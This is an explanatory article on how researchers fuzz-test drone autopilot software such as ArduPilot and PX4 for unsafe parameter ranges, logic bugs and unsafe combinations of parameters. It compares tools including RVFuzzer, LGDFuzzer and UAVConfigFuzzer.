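# Finding Software Bugs in Robotic Vehicles: Configuration Errors, Logic Flaws and Cyber-Physical Inconsistencies

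## How robotic vehicles are controlled and how their software is tested

A robotic vehicle is a drone, rover, aircraft, boat or similar machine controlled by software called an autopilot, which runs on a small onboard computer. Many times a second, the autopilot reads the sensors, computes where the vehicle is and how it is moving, compares the result with where the vehicle should be, and corrects the motors.

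Most research on bugs in this software uses two open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, which many commercial vehicles also run. ArduPilot comes in versions for different machines, including Plane, Rover and Copter (also known as ArduCopter), which is for multirotor drones and helicopters. PX4 has a single codebase for everything from quadcopters to submarines.

Ordinary programs often stop or corrupt their own memory when they fail, but an autopilot can fly a drone into the ground while every instruction executes without error. Such bugs can be hard to detect by monitoring the computer alone, which is the main reason autopilot software needs its own testing methods.

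### One control cycle

The cycle begins with sensors. An inertial measurement unit measures rotation and acceleration, and a GPS receiver, a compass and an altitude sensor usually supplement it. No single sensor measures the vehicle's full state, so a component called the estimator combines their readings into one estimate of its position, velocity and attitude (how it is tilted and turned). According to the PX4 documentation, most PX4 drivers for inertial sensors take 1,000 samples a second and publish a combined reading 250 times a second. Every later step relies on the estimate, so if it is wrong, the rest of the software will steer the vehicle using incorrect information about its state.

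The other ingredient is the setpoint, the target state that the software computes for the controller to follow. A controller takes a setpoint and the estimated state and outputs a correction that should bring the two together. Autopilots chain several controllers in a cascade, so that the output of one becomes the setpoint of the next. Suppose a gust pushes a hovering quadcopter two metres east of the point it should hold. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* and ArduPilot's *Copter Position Control and Navigation* describe nearly the same sequence:

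1. The position controller turns the two-metre error into a target velocity towards the west.
2. The velocity controller compares that target with the estimated velocity and outputs a desired acceleration.
3. A quadcopter has no sideways propeller and must lean to move sideways, so the software converts the acceleration into a lean angle and an amount of thrust.
4. The attitude controller turns the difference between the desired and the actual angle into a rotation rate, and a rate controller turns the error in that rate into a turning command.
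5. A mixer translates the turning command and the thrust into a separate command for each motor.

The last step can fail for purely physical reasons. A hard roll at low thrust may require negative thrust from one motor, and the mixer then has to reduce the roll or raise the total thrust. According to ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control*, ArduPilot repeats the attitude part of this work 400 times a second on the widely used Pixhawk flight controller board.

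A vehicle can move along three axes and rotate about each of them, and each of these six degrees of freedom has its own controllers. The controllers depend on one another, as the lean in step 3 shows. *RVFUZZER* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes each controller by its reference state, which comes from the controller upstream, and its observed state, which comes from the sensors. This distinction matters for testing because a velocity controller can follow its reference perfectly and still take the vehicle to the wrong place if the reference is wrong.

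### What a controller gain does

A gain is the number by which a controller multiplies an error to get its correction. PX4's *Parameter Reference* defines the roll gain as the desired rotation speed, in radians per second, for an error of one radian, and gives 4.0 as the default. If a drone is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target roll angle, the controller therefore commands it to rotate at 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second.

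A larger gain can remove the error faster, but it is not always better, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a vehicle starts 10 metres from its target and corrects its course once a second. At each correction, the controller sets the velocity to the gain times the remaining distance, and the vehicle keeps that velocity until the next correction. If *e* is the distance and *k* the gain, the distance one second later is (1 − *k*) × *e*. A negative distance means the vehicle has passed the target.

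| Time | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1.5 | Gain 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 1 s | 5 m | −5 m | −15 m |
| 2 s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 3 s | 1.25 m | −1.25 m | −33.75 m |

With the lowest gain, the vehicle reaches its target smoothly. With the middle one, it overshoots but still settles. With the highest, each correction is bigger than the error, and the vehicle swings further out every second. Real autopilots correct far more often than this, but motors need time to respond and sensor readings arrive slightly late, so a gain that is too high has a similar effect. PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)* warns that large gains can cause dangerous oscillations and small ones can make the vehicle sluggish.

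Most controllers in the cascade have up to three gains. The proportional gain acts on the present error, as above. The integral gain acts on error that has built up over time, for instance in a steady wind, and the derivative gain damps the motion. A controller with all three is a PID controller.

No set of gains suits every vehicle. In one of the two forms of PX4's rate controller, typical integral gains range from 0.5 for a winged aircraft that takes off vertically to 8 for a small racing drone. Users therefore have to be able to change the gains, sometimes in flight, when the payload or weather changes. The software has to accept a wide range of values, some of which will be wrong for a given vehicle.

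### Flight modes, missions and MAVLink

The flight mode is the autopilot state that determines where the setpoint comes from and how the vehicle responds to commands. ArduPilot's *Flight Modes* lists 25 modes for Copter, ten of which pilots use regularly. In Stabilize, the software only keeps the craft level, and the pilot does the rest. Loiter holds position and altitude until the pilot moves a stick. Auto flies a stored mission, Guided flies to single points that a ground station sends, and RTL (return to launch) brings the vehicle back to where it took off. PX4's Hold, Mission and Return modes are close equivalents of Loiter, Auto and RTL.

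The same stick movement can have different effects in different modes. In ArduPilot's altitude-hold mode the throttle stick sets a rate of climb, while in Auto the autopilot ignores it. The mode also determines which parts of the cascade run, and PX4 bypasses the position controller in some modes. The vehicle may enter many modes only when it has a valid position, typically from GPS. A mode change can come from a switch on the pilot's radio, a command inside a mission, or another computer, so the software has to handle changes at awkward moments.

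A mission is a stored list of waypoints and actions. The pilot can interrupt a mission by switching to another mode, and the vehicle resumes from the last command when it returns to Auto, according to ArduPilot's *Auto Mode*.

A ground station, which is a program on the operator's laptop or tablet, usually sends missions, commands and parameter changes to the vehicle through MAVLink, a lightweight message protocol for drones. A MAVLink command names an action, such as taking off, and carries up to seven numbers. The autopilot replies with an acknowledgement, and the sender repeats the command if none arrives. PX4's *MAVLink Messaging* warns that messages are unauthenticated by default, so any device that can reach the vehicle over the link can send it commands unless the operator turns on message signing. The autopilot's checks on incoming messages therefore have to guard against malicious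 commands as well as operator mistakes.

### Three kinds of input

The first kind of input is configuration parameters, which are named settings, such as gains, speed limits and altitudes, that the vehicle stores and users can change before or during a flight. PX4's reference lists a minimum, maximum, default and unit for many of them. These limits are not always a useful guide to safety. One setting for avoiding other aircraft, the shortest acceptable time to a collision, has a default of 60 seconds and a permitted maximum of 900 million seconds, which is more than 28 years.

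The second kind is commands, which the ground station sends one at a time or the vehicle loads as a mission. The third is the environment, which includes wind, temperature, and anything else that reaches the software through its sensors. Testers can use a simulator to set conditions that an operator can't control, such as wind.

Robotic vehicle software has many inputs. Kim and colleagues found 247 configurable control parameters in ArduPilot, many of which several controllers share. Wang, Zheng and colleagues counted more broadly in *ADGFUZZ* (2026) and found over 4,000 configuration parameters and simulation variables in ArduCopter, plus 164 commands. More than 200 of the parameters regulate attitude and rotation rate, and more than 500 concern sensors.

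Inputs interact, so testing each one alone, though feasible, is not enough. Wang and colleagues give the example of a parameter that reshapes the throttle curve and a command that sets the throttle directly. Both act on the same physical quantity, and together they can leave the software in an inconsistent state. Four thousand settings make about eight million pairs. Testing each pair in a one-minute flight would take about fifteen years, even with only one choice of values per pair, one flight mode and one kind of weather. Because exhaustive testing is impractical, published methods differ largely in how they choose the small part of this space that they test.

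### Flying in simulation

Nearly all of this testing happens in software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the autopilot code runs on an ordinary computer against a simulated vehicle. ArduPilot's *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* describes the program as a build of the autopilot with a normal C++ compiler, so the tests run the same code that flies the real vehicle. A flight dynamics model replaces the physical vehicle. It receives the motor outputs, computes how the vehicle would move, and returns the matching sensor readings for the next control cycle.

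Crashing a simulated vehicle is much cheaper than crashing a real one, as ArduPilot's *Simulation* points out. PX4 and its simulators run in lockstep, so neither can get ahead of the other. According to PX4's *Simulation*, this makes it possible to run flights faster than real time, or to pause one and step through the code. The simulator also provides the vehicle's true position, attitude and speed, which are not available in a real flight. A tester can log these values and compare them with the autopilot's estimates.

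Testing research across robotics also focuses more on simulation than on the real world. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, mapped 247 papers on testing robots. Of the 59 that dealt with the test environment, 43 concerned simulation and 13 concerned the real world, although simulators only partly reproduce friction, sensor noise and changing surroundings.

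### Fuzzing and the problem of the oracle

Fuzzing means testing a program with many generated inputs. For an autopilot, one run typically means starting the simulated vehicle, sending it on a mission, changing some parameters, commands or weather during the mission, and recording what happens. The fuzzer, the program that generates the inputs, often uses this record to choose the next ones. A fuzzer for a file-reading library can try thousands of inputs a second. A simulated flight takes much longer, even when the simulation is sped up, so a fuzzer for vehicles needs to avoid wasting runs.

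It also needs a way to tell a bad run from a good one. Chur and colleagues, following the standard theory of software testing, give every test case four elements: the state beforehand, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. The oracle is the rule for deciding whether the observed behaviour is wrong. Conventional fuzzers can use a simple oracle, which reports a bug if the program crashes or a tool detects it writing outside its own memory. This oracle doesn't require anyone to specify what the program is supposed to do.

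An oracle that detects crashes finds memory errors in autopilots, but it misses faults that leave the program running. If a wrong sign in a formula makes a drone fly north when its mission leads south, the formula still yields a valid number, the mixer turns it into valid motor commands, and the loop continues 400 times a second. This is a fault only because the drone was meant to do something else, so the oracle has to include some description of the intended behavior.

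One way to detect bugs is to compare the estimated state with the setpoint, which reveals when a vehicle cannot follow its own controller. This misses cases where the setpoint itself has drifted from the mission, so Kim and colleagues check for both problems. A healthy drone also wobbles in a gust and recovers, so testers must decide how large a deviation must be, and how long it must last, to count as a bug. Stricter thresholds catch more real faults but also produce more false alarms. Other oracles use written rules about how the vehicle should behave in a given mode, so they miss faults the rules don't cover.

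### Three classes of bug

An **input validation bug** is a missing or wrong check that lets the software accept an unsafe parameter value. Kim and colleagues describe an angular control parameter whose published range was wrong. An operator could choose a value within that range, the autopilot would accept it, and the vehicle could crash.

A **logic bug** makes a vehicle behave incorrectly without crashing its software. Wang and colleagues discuss one from ArduPilot's navigation code. The software moved a virtual target along the planned route for the drone to follow, and it counted a waypoint as reached when the target arrived there. A lower limit in one formula kept the target moving at no less than a tenth of its normal rate, even when strong wind held the drone back, so the autopilot could mark a waypoint as complete while the drone was still hundreds of metres away. The developers have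 since lowered the limit to zero, which allows the target to stop while the drone catches up. An oracle that relied on the autopilot's own record of completed waypoints would have passed this flight.

A **cyber-physical inconsistency** occurs when the result of a safety check doesn't match the actual physical situation. For example, a landing check may report ground contact while the drone is still in the air. Most drones have no contact switch under their feet, so the software infers contact from indirect signs such as thrust, and it can be wrong. Code that relies on the check may then stop the motors in the air, as it would after a landing.

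## Parameter values that are accepted but unsafe

Input validation bugs concern the range of values that an autopilot should accept for a parameter. ArduPilot's *Complete Parameter List*, for example, gives a range of 910 to 1100 for the throttle signal level below which a rover's failsafe starts.

Kim and colleagues, who introduced the term "input validation bug" with their testing tool RVFuzzer, divide these bugs into two kinds. In a range implementation bug, the documented range is correct but the software does not enforce it. In a range specification bug, the documented range itself contains unsafe values, so software that enforces it will still accept them. Suppose the documentation allows 0 to 10 for some gain. If the software accepts 50 and the vehicle becomes unstable, that is an implementation bug. If the vehicle is already unstable at 8, that is a specification bug. A developer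 can fix an implementation bug by adding a check, but fixing a specification bug requires finding out what the safe range is.

A small implementation mistake, since repaired, affected the ArduPilot function that changed the mission speed. The function was supposed to reject new speeds below a minimum, but it compared the minimum with the current speed instead. Once the vehicle was flying slower than the minimum, the software refused every further change, including an instruction to speed up. The minimum in the code was also five times the documented one.

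Developers also encounter incorrect parameter limits in ordinary maintenance. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises a classification of 569 real issues in autopilot software into eight categories, one of which is incorrect parameter limits, such as allowing negative values.

### A value that is safe on only one airframe

The two definitions are harder to apply when hardware differs. For example, a gain might have a documented range of 0 to 10, where 8 suits a small racing drone but makes a heavier aircraft oscillate. The software accepts 8 on both. This is not an implementation bug, because the check enforces the documented range as designed.

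Under Kim and colleagues' definition, the accepted range is a specification bug for the heavier aircraft. The same range is harmless on the racing drone, so whether it contains a bug depends on the vehicle as well as the numbers. Kim and colleagues give three reasons why a fixed range can be wrong: vehicles have different hardware, parameters depend on one another, and the environment changes. Cutting the range to 0 to 5 would protect the heavier aircraft but make the racing drone impossible to tune properly, so no single range works for both.

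Now suppose the documented range is 0 to 5 but the software accepts 8. Both vehicles lack the check, but the value harms only the heavier one. RVFuzzer reports a bug only after an unstable flight, so it would find the missing check on the heavier aircraft and miss it on the racing drone. All its published results come from a simulated quadcopter, the 3DR IRIS+. Kim and colleagues say that the effects of wind, in particular, need testing for each type of vehicle.

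### How RVFuzzer recognises an unstable flight

RVFuzzer works without the autopilot's source code. It runs the compiled program in a simulator, sends parameter changes through ordinary ground station software, and reads the autopilot's flight log. For each controller, the log contains the reference state *r*, the observed state *x* and the target set by the mission. RVFuzzer applies two rules to these values.

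The first rule measures how far the observed state strays from the reference state over a time window of length *w*:

*deviation*(*t*) = ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʷ |*r*(*s*) − *x*(*s*)| / *w* d*s*

This is the average size of the error during the window. The absolute value stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, which matters for a drone that swings from side to side. If the result exceeds a threshold, RVFuzzer reports a deviation.

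Suppose a drone should hold its altitude for 10 seconds but is 1 metre off for the first five seconds and 5 metres off for the rest. The integral of the error is 1 × 5 + 5 × 5 = 30 metre-seconds, and dividing by 10 seconds gives a deviation of 3 metres. The threshold for altitude is 2.06 metres in ArduPilot and 3.43 metres in PX4, so RVFuzzer would report this flight in ArduPilot but not in PX4. If a gust pushed the drone 5 metres off for only two seconds, the deviation would be 1 metre, which is below both thresholds.

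The window is the time the vehicle takes to fly from one waypoint to the next, so a disturbance raises the average error less on a long leg. The same 30 metre-seconds of error averages only 1 metre when spread over 30 seconds. To set the thresholds, Kim and colleagues flew their test mission and thirty others and applied the three-sigma rule to the largest deviations. This rule conventionally puts the limit three standard deviations above the mean. Most of the resulting thresholds are looser for PX4 than for ArduPilot. For vertical speed, the threshold is 2.28 metres per second for PX4 and 0.26 for ArduPilot. RVFuzzer does not check acceleration, because oscillating readings could cause false alarms, but an acceleration fault also affects velocity or rotation rate, which it does check.

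Under the second rule, RVFuzzer reports a deviation if the gap between the reference state and the mission target stays above a threshold. A vehicle with the ArduPilot speed bug, for instance, could follow its slow reference speed accurately, so its average error would stay near zero even though it flew far more slowly than the operator had asked.

Both rules test whether the vehicle is stable and on course, which is only part of safety. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) object in *PGFUZZ* that a search for control instability cannot detect a drone that opens its parachute too close to the ground.

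### Searching for the limit

For each adjustable parameter, RVFuzzer needs a default and the widest range of values the software could accept. It takes the default from published documentation. To find the range, it can send an extremely large or small value and read back what the autopilot stored, since ArduPilot and PX4 may replace such a value with their own maximum or minimum. Otherwise it uses the range of the data type, which for a 32-bit integer is about -2 billion to 2 billion.

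RVFuzzer then searches for the highest and lowest safe values separately, with every other parameter at its default. It uses binary search, which halves the remaining range after each test flight. For example, a hypothetical parameter might have a default of 4 and a maximum of 100, with the vehicle stable up to 20. The first flight would test 52, the midpoint between 4 and 100.

| Flight | Value tested | Result | The limit must lie between |
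|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | unstable | 4 and 52 |
| 2 | 28 | unstable | 4 and 28 |
| 3 | 16 | stable | 16 and 28 |
| 4 | 22 | unstable | 16 and 22 |
| 5 | 19 | stable | 19 and 22 |
| 6 | 20.5 | unstable | 19 and 20.5 |

The search stops when the next value would differ from the last by no more than a chosen minimum. If that minimum is 1, it stops here, because the next value would be 19.75. Six flights have located the limit to within 1.5, whereas testing every whole number above the default would take 96. (The published pseudocode calculates the first value as half the difference between maximum and default, or 48 here, but the paper's text and Kim and colleagues' slides both use the midpoint.)

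Comparing the result with the documentation shows which kind of bug is present. If the documented maximum is 15, the documented range is safe but the software accepts unsafe values above it, which is an implementation bug. If the documented maximum is 50, the documentation allows unsafe values from 20.5 to 50, which is a specification bug. The software also accepts values from 50 to 100, which is an implementation bug.

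### Varying other parameters and the wind

A limit found with every other parameter at its default may not hold when an operator has changed several. RVFuzzer therefore repeats the search for a target parameter's limits under every combination of settings for the other parameters. Each of these is set to its default, or to the lowest or highest value that its own search found safe. This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations per target when there are six parameters in total, and more than a billion when there are twenty. Even when the procedure is practical, it tries no values between the default and the extremes, and Kim and colleagues call its result an incomplete set of constraints.

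PX4's pitch control shows why the extra search can matter. High gains make a drone react strongly to small errors in its pitch angle, and a separate limit on the rotation rate restrains that reaction. Raising the limit does little harm at default gains, but at high gains it can let the drone oscillate. RVFuzzer found 0.4% of the documented range for this limit unsafe with the other parameters at their defaults, and 88.1% with them at their extremes.

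The fuzzer also changes the simulated environment. Its test mission includes sharp turns, like those a drone makes to avoid a building, and the fuzzer repeats flights in calm air, medium wind and strong wind. The gusts come from every direction in steps of 30 degrees, and some blow vertically or at a slant.

Wind enlarged the unsafe ranges of four parameters, two of them by less than one percentage point. The two with larger increases both limit how far the drone may lean. If the limit is too tight, the drone cannot produce enough sideways force to hold its course in wind or complete a turn. One of these parameters had no unsafe values until the wind was strong, when 13.2% of its documented range became unsafe. For the other, the unsafe share rose from 0.4% in calm air to 16.8% in strong wind.

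### What the tests found

Kim and colleagues tested ArduPilot 3.5 and PX4 1.8 on a desktop computer. They adapted the mission from a 2013 autonomous vehicle competition course, shortening the legs and raising the speed so that each run took less time. They report 89 input validation bugs, 87 of them new.

| Part of the software | ArduPilot: implementation | ArduPilot: specification | PX4: implementation | PX4: specification |
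|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 27 | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| Sensors | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Missions | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 6 | 27 | 20 |

The paper says the test session lasted 8 days in one place and 8 hours in another. Eight days is almost certainly right, because the same team's slides also give that figure and a rough calculation suggests that 8 hours is too short. If RVFuzzer tested all 247 of ArduPilot's control parameters with six flights for each of two limits, it would need 2,964 flights. Han, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, say one RVFuzzer mission takes 20 to 120 seconds. Even at 20 seconds each, the flights would take more than 16 hours, not counting PX4, wind or combinations of parameters.

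The 89 bugs affect 63 parameters, and 63 of the bugs are implementation bugs. RVFuzzer assigns each implementation bug to one parameter, so the figures imply that the software failed to enforce a safe limit for all 63 parameters and that 26 of them also had an unsafe documented range. Enforcing the documented ranges would therefore have fixed all the implementation bugs but left unsafe values available for 26 parameters.

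Some of those documented ranges were mostly unsafe. For one PX4 parameter, 90% of the range made the simulated drone unstable, and for three others, close to 100% did. These figures assume default values for the other parameters. Kim and colleagues note that the three can take a wide range of values if an operator adjusts the rest to match. They also say the search over single parameters found all 26 specification bugs, but their chart shows that it missed one. Neither that search nor the search over combinations found unsafe values for an ArduPilot lean limit, and only the tests in strong wind did.

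### Whether instability only grows

The binary search needs fewer test flights because it assumes that once a parameter value makes the vehicle unstable, moving further from the default can only maintain or worsen the instability. After an unstable flight at 52, RVFuzzer never tests 60 or 90. Likewise, if 16 is stable, it treats every value between the default and 16 as stable.

Kim and colleagues defend the assumption with root locus analysis, a standard method in control theory. A linear control loop is stable, meaning that disturbances die away, if every root of its characteristic equation has a negative real part. As a gain changes, the roots move along curves, and the team argues that stability changes in only one direction because these curves follow asymptotes. They treat other parameters separately. A sensor calibration error acts like a constant disturbance, which does more harm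 as it grows, and a larger angle limit permits a larger overshoot.

For a simple model of a vehicle, the claim about gains is correct. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, describe motion along one axis by a second-order equation with two constants, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and add a PID controller with gains *k*ₚ, *k*ᵢ and *k*d. The loop is stable if *k*ᵢ, *k*ₚ + *a*₁ and *k*d + *a*₂ are all positive and

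(*k*ₚ + *a*₁)(*k*d + *a*₂) > *k*ᵢ.

If the two factors on the left are 3 and 2, the vehicle is stable for every positive integral gain below 6 and unstable for every one above 6. Increasing either of the other gains only makes the left side larger. So each gain has a single boundary between stable and unstable values, which a binary search will find.

More complicated loops need not behave this way, even when they are linear. An asymptote determines where a root ends up, but the root may cross into the unstable region and back on the way there. Consider an invented loop with gain *K* and the characteristic equation

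*s*³ + (2 + *K*)*s*² + (2 + *K*)*s* + 9*K* = 0.

The same stability test requires *K* to be positive and (2 + *K*)² to exceed 9*K*. The loop is stable at *K* = 0.5, where the two sides are 6.25 and 4.5, unstable at *K* = 2, where they are 16 and 18, and stable again at *K* = 5, where they are 49 and 45. Between the default of 0.5 and the maximum of 10, the unstable values run from 1 to 4. A binary search over this range would first test 5.25, which is stable, and then test only higher values. Those are also stable, so the search would report the whole range as safe.

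Real vehicles depart further from the theory because motors have limited power and aerodynamic forces are not linear. *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes tests that deliberately break the assumptions behind linear models. The tests succeeded on a drone, an electric motor and an aircraft. *ConTest*, a later fuzzer for parameter values, uses a different part of control theory, Lyapunov functions, and offers a guarantee about its searches as long as the errors in its model stay within a known bound.

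If safe and unsafe values alternate, the search can label unsafe values as safe or safe values as unsafe. Suppose the invented parameter with a limit of 20 is also unsafe between 8 and 12. None of the six flights in the table uses a value in that range, so their results would be the same, and RVFuzzer would label the range safe. If instead the vehicle were stable again between 60 and 70, RVFuzzer would not test those values after the failure at 52 and would wrongly label them unsafe. The first mistake is more serious for an operator, since the second only makes the permitted range narrower than necessary.

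Han and colleagues report a real case of the first mistake, which occurred when they applied the search to an ArduPilot parameter that specifies a motion sensor's position on the vehicle. The first midpoint was stable, so the search skipped every value between it and the default, including a stretch next to the default that contained unsafe configurations. They also ran the search over combinations of parameters and then tested configurations within the ranges it had classified as safe. Simulated flights confirmed that 185 of these were unsafe. These cases may come from interactions between parameters, so they do not necessarily mean that any one parameter has alternating safe and unsafe ranges.

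In Han and colleagues' runs, the single-parameter search judged all or nearly all of the range safe for three sensor-position parameters, while Kim and colleagues had found more than 80% of the documented range unsafe for each. The teams used different ArduPilot versions, simulators and tests for instability. Han and colleagues also probably had to build their own version of RVFuzzer, since Wang, Dong and colleagues say it is not open source. A midpoint that happened to test as safe could explain the difference, but so could any of these changes, which weakens the comparison.

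The most extensive measurements partly support the assumption. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested a grid of PID gains in four flight modes of ArduPilot and four of PX4, using about 7,000 hours of processor time. They found no isolated regions of safe or unsafe values. The boundary was nearly straight in some cases and jagged in others, with a zone where safe and unsafe configurations were mixed. A binary search in such a zone could report different limits depending on which values it tests.

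This zone is large enough to affect results. When the team disabled the part of their search that explores it, the share of unsafe configurations they missed rose from 15.3% to 37.9%. Some of the mixing may come from errors in the oracle, which classified small, harmless deviations in circular flight as failures. The grid covered only about one in ten of the possible configurations, so it could have missed narrow gaps. It also left out sensor positions, where Han and colleagues found their gaps.

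Alternating ranges would not remove any of the 63 parameters from RVFuzzer's results, because each had to cause at least one unstable flight to be included. But they would change how much of each range is unsafe, and therefore the percentages that Kim and colleagues report. They also matter to a developer who wants to use RVFuzzer's output as the new permitted range, because most values in it have never been flown.

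## Unsafe combinations of parameters and faster ways to search for them

Two parameter values can each be safe alone but unsafe together. PX4 has one parameter for a drone's normal cruise speed and another for its maximum horizontal speed, and ordinary values of either cause no trouble. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *UAVConfigFuzzer* that when an operator sets the maximum below the cruise speed, the drone can fly backwards, make erratic loops and fail to fly stably.

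Setting a separate range for each parameter is a poor way to prevent this. Suppose both can take whole-number values from 1 to 20 metres per second. Of the 400 possible pairs, 190 have a maximum below the cruise speed. A developer could exclude all 190 by capping the cruise speed at 10 and requiring a maximum of at least 10. But that leaves only 10 × 11 = 110 pairs, so it also excludes 100 of the 210 acceptable ones. No other cutoff keeps more.

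A check that compares the two parameters directly would keep all 210 pairs, but a developer first has to know that the parameters are related. Zhou and colleagues found 16 such relations among the PX4 parameters they studied. PX4's user guide lists only six of them and omits the rule about cruise speed.

### What it costs to test combinations

If each of *n* parameters can take *v* values, there are *v*ⁿ combinations. The table below assumes ten values per parameter. Its third column uses 28.47 seconds per flight, the average that Zhou and colleagues measured for ten-waypoint missions with the Gazebo simulator running at its maximum speed. At normal speed, the missions took 138 seconds. The last column uses 27 milliseconds, the average runtime of the program they wrote to replace the simulator.

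| Parameters | Combinations | At 28.47 seconds each | At 27 milliseconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 47 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 hours | 27 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | 330 days | 7.5 hours |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 90 trillion years | 86 billion years |

Many parameters have more than ten plausible values. For just three ArduPilot gains, the ranges and step sizes that Wang, Dong and colleagues give in RouthSearch produce about 6 million combinations. Their exhaustive test in one flight mode took 9,067 processor hours, a little over a year. If they tested all 6 million, each combination took only about five seconds. But they say elsewhere that one simulated flight takes hundreds of seconds, so they may have used a coarser grid than the one they describe.

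A thousandfold speedup makes it feasible to search six parameters but not twenty, so a search also has to choose its tests well. LGDFuzzer and UAVConfigFuzzer replace most simulated flights with a quicker calculation, which they use to choose which configurations to fly. RouthSearch and ConTest use control theory to guide the search.

### LGDFuzzer: predicting flights from logs

Han and colleagues designed LGDFuzzer around a neural network that learns from flight logs how a drone moves from one moment to the next. They tested it on ArduPilot 4.0.3, with 20 parameters that affect the drone's attitude and rotation rate. The method has five steps:

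1. The team flies one mission many times in a simulator with different configurations, and discards the logs of unstable flights. Their main experiment recorded 308,533 log entries.
2. They train a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network for sequences. It takes four consecutive records of the drone's attitude, rotation rate, sensor readings and configuration, and predicts the next attitude and rotation rate.
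3. To score a new configuration, LGDFuzzer inserts it into a short stretch of a recorded flight and runs the network. The score is the distance between the predicted next state and the recorded one.
4. A genetic algorithm searches for configurations with high scores.
5. Simulated flights test the best candidates.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, alters and mixes them, and retains those that score best. LGDFuzzer's population has 1,000 configurations. It changes a configuration *x* by moving it part of the way towards the best one found so far and adding part of the difference between two random ones:

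*y* = *x* + 0.4 (*x*_best − *x*) + 0.4 (*x*₁ − *x*₂)

If a gain is 4 in the current configuration, 9 in the best one, and 6 and 5 in the random ones, its new value is 4 + 2 + 0.4 = 6.4. LGDFuzzer then mixes old and new values and repeats the process for up to 200 generations. Because all 20 parameters can change at once, the search can reach combinations that RVFuzzer would skip, since RVFuzzer tests the other parameters only at their defaults and extremes.

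The team ran this search on 465 stretches of flight, kept the ten best configurations from each, and had 2,319 left after removing duplicates. Simulated flights confirmed that 2,036 of them (88%) were incorrect. Of these, 968 required more thrust than the motors could supply, 500 took the drone off course, two caused a crash, and two left the drone stuck in place. The other 564 exposed a gap in ArduPilot's checks, which block takeoff with these configurations but allow them to be set once the drone is flying.

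Han and colleagues also confirmed 106 incorrect configurations on real drones. In one flight, the drone left its planned path, and manually switching it to landing mode did not restore control.

The network was less impressive at sorting 1,500 configurations into correct and incorrect. The team reports an accuracy of 86.9%, a precision of 87.8% and a recall of 98.8%. These figures are only possible together if about 88% of the sample belonged to one class, so giving every configuration that label would have been about as accurate. The size of the predicted deviation is more useful. It averaged 14.7 for incorrect configurations and 9.6 for correct ones, and the genetic algorithm uses it to rank candidates.

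The share of candidates that failed in simulation also varied with the search. With only six parameters, 714 of 1,199 candidates failed (60%). Within the ranges that RVFuzzer had classified as safe, 185 of 727 failed (25%). A lower rate is natural there because RVFuzzer had already excluded many unsafe values.

For six parameters, LGDFuzzer took about 26 minutes: 696 seconds to collect logs, 700 to train the network and 156 to search. RVFuzzer's combination search took more than two hours. However, LGDFuzzer's total leaves out the flights that confirm the candidates, so the comparison favours it. Testing 1,000 candidates one after another at 20 seconds each would add more than five hours, although several simulators can run in parallel to shorten this.

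LGDFuzzer also uses its results to suggest parameter ranges, which have the same problem as the developer's cap on cruise speed. The narrowest of three published examples contains 28 of the tested configurations, one of them incorrect. The widest contains 236, of which 133 are incorrect. These shares overstate the risk of an ordinary configuration because LGDFuzzer had selected configurations that looked dangerous, but they show how much freedom an operator gives up for safety when each parameter has its own range.

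LGDFuzzer's main assumption is that its training logs resemble the flights it has to predict. Han and colleagues left out unstable flights because their erratic data could spoil the training, so the network has to extrapolate when a drone begins to lose control. The logs also come from a single mission, and Zhou and colleagues object that a predictor trained this way may not work for new missions. A vehicle that handles differently would probably need new logs too. Because the network predicts only attitude and rotation rate, a configuration that makes a drone fly smoothly to the wrong place could get a low score and never be tested in the simulated flight that would expose the fault.

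A single bad prediction can also send the search in the wrong direction. ICSEARCHER, another fuzzer with an LSTM predictor, adds up the errors over a stretch of flight to reduce the effect of mispredictions and sensor noise (ISCLab slides, 2026).

### UAVConfigFuzzer: running only the setpoint code

UAVConfigFuzzer needs no training logs because it uses PX4's own code to estimate where the drone will go. PX4's trajectory generator takes a mission's waypoints and limits on speed, acceleration and similar quantities, and produces a smooth series of setpoints. Zhou and colleagues compiled this module as a separate program. They reason that if the setpoints depart from the mission, the drone will too, because the controller is designed to follow them.

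The tool first analyses the source code to find the limits of each parameter and the comparisons between parameters. It found 19 sets of limits and 16 comparisons, all of which matched the team's own reading of the code. The user guide agreed with the code on both the minimum and the maximum for only two of the 19 parameters, partly because it often gives recommended values instead of the hard limits in the code.

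The search then starts with 100 random values of one parameter, with all others at their defaults. For each value, the separate program computes the setpoints for a whole mission, and UAVConfigFuzzer calculates three scores:

- The score for rapid ascent or descent is the largest vertical acceleration.
- The score for deviation is the largest distance between a setpoint and the planned route.
- The score for interruption rises as the lowest speed approaches zero, and is infinite if the mission never finishes.

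The tool uses the five highest-scoring values as starting points for 100 new ones, each within 50% of a starting point, and repeats this 200 times. In a second stage, it varies one parameter while setting related parameters to their minimum, maximum or default. It runs a simulator only at the end of each stage, to confirm the suspicious values.

The first stage needs about 20,000 missions per parameter. These take nine minutes at 27 milliseconds each, but would take more than six days in the simulator.

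Zhou and colleagues found 14 incorrect configurations in PX4 1.15.0 and reproduced them on a real quadcopter. RVFuzzer missed five of them. Two of the five involve parameters with a single unsafe value in the middle of an otherwise safe range. One of these parameters is an overall speed limit. Unless this limit is negative, PX4 overwrites the maximum horizontal speed with it. A limit of zero therefore makes the maximum zero, and the drone stays where it is, while nearby values work normally. A binary search would find the zero only if a midpoint landed on it.

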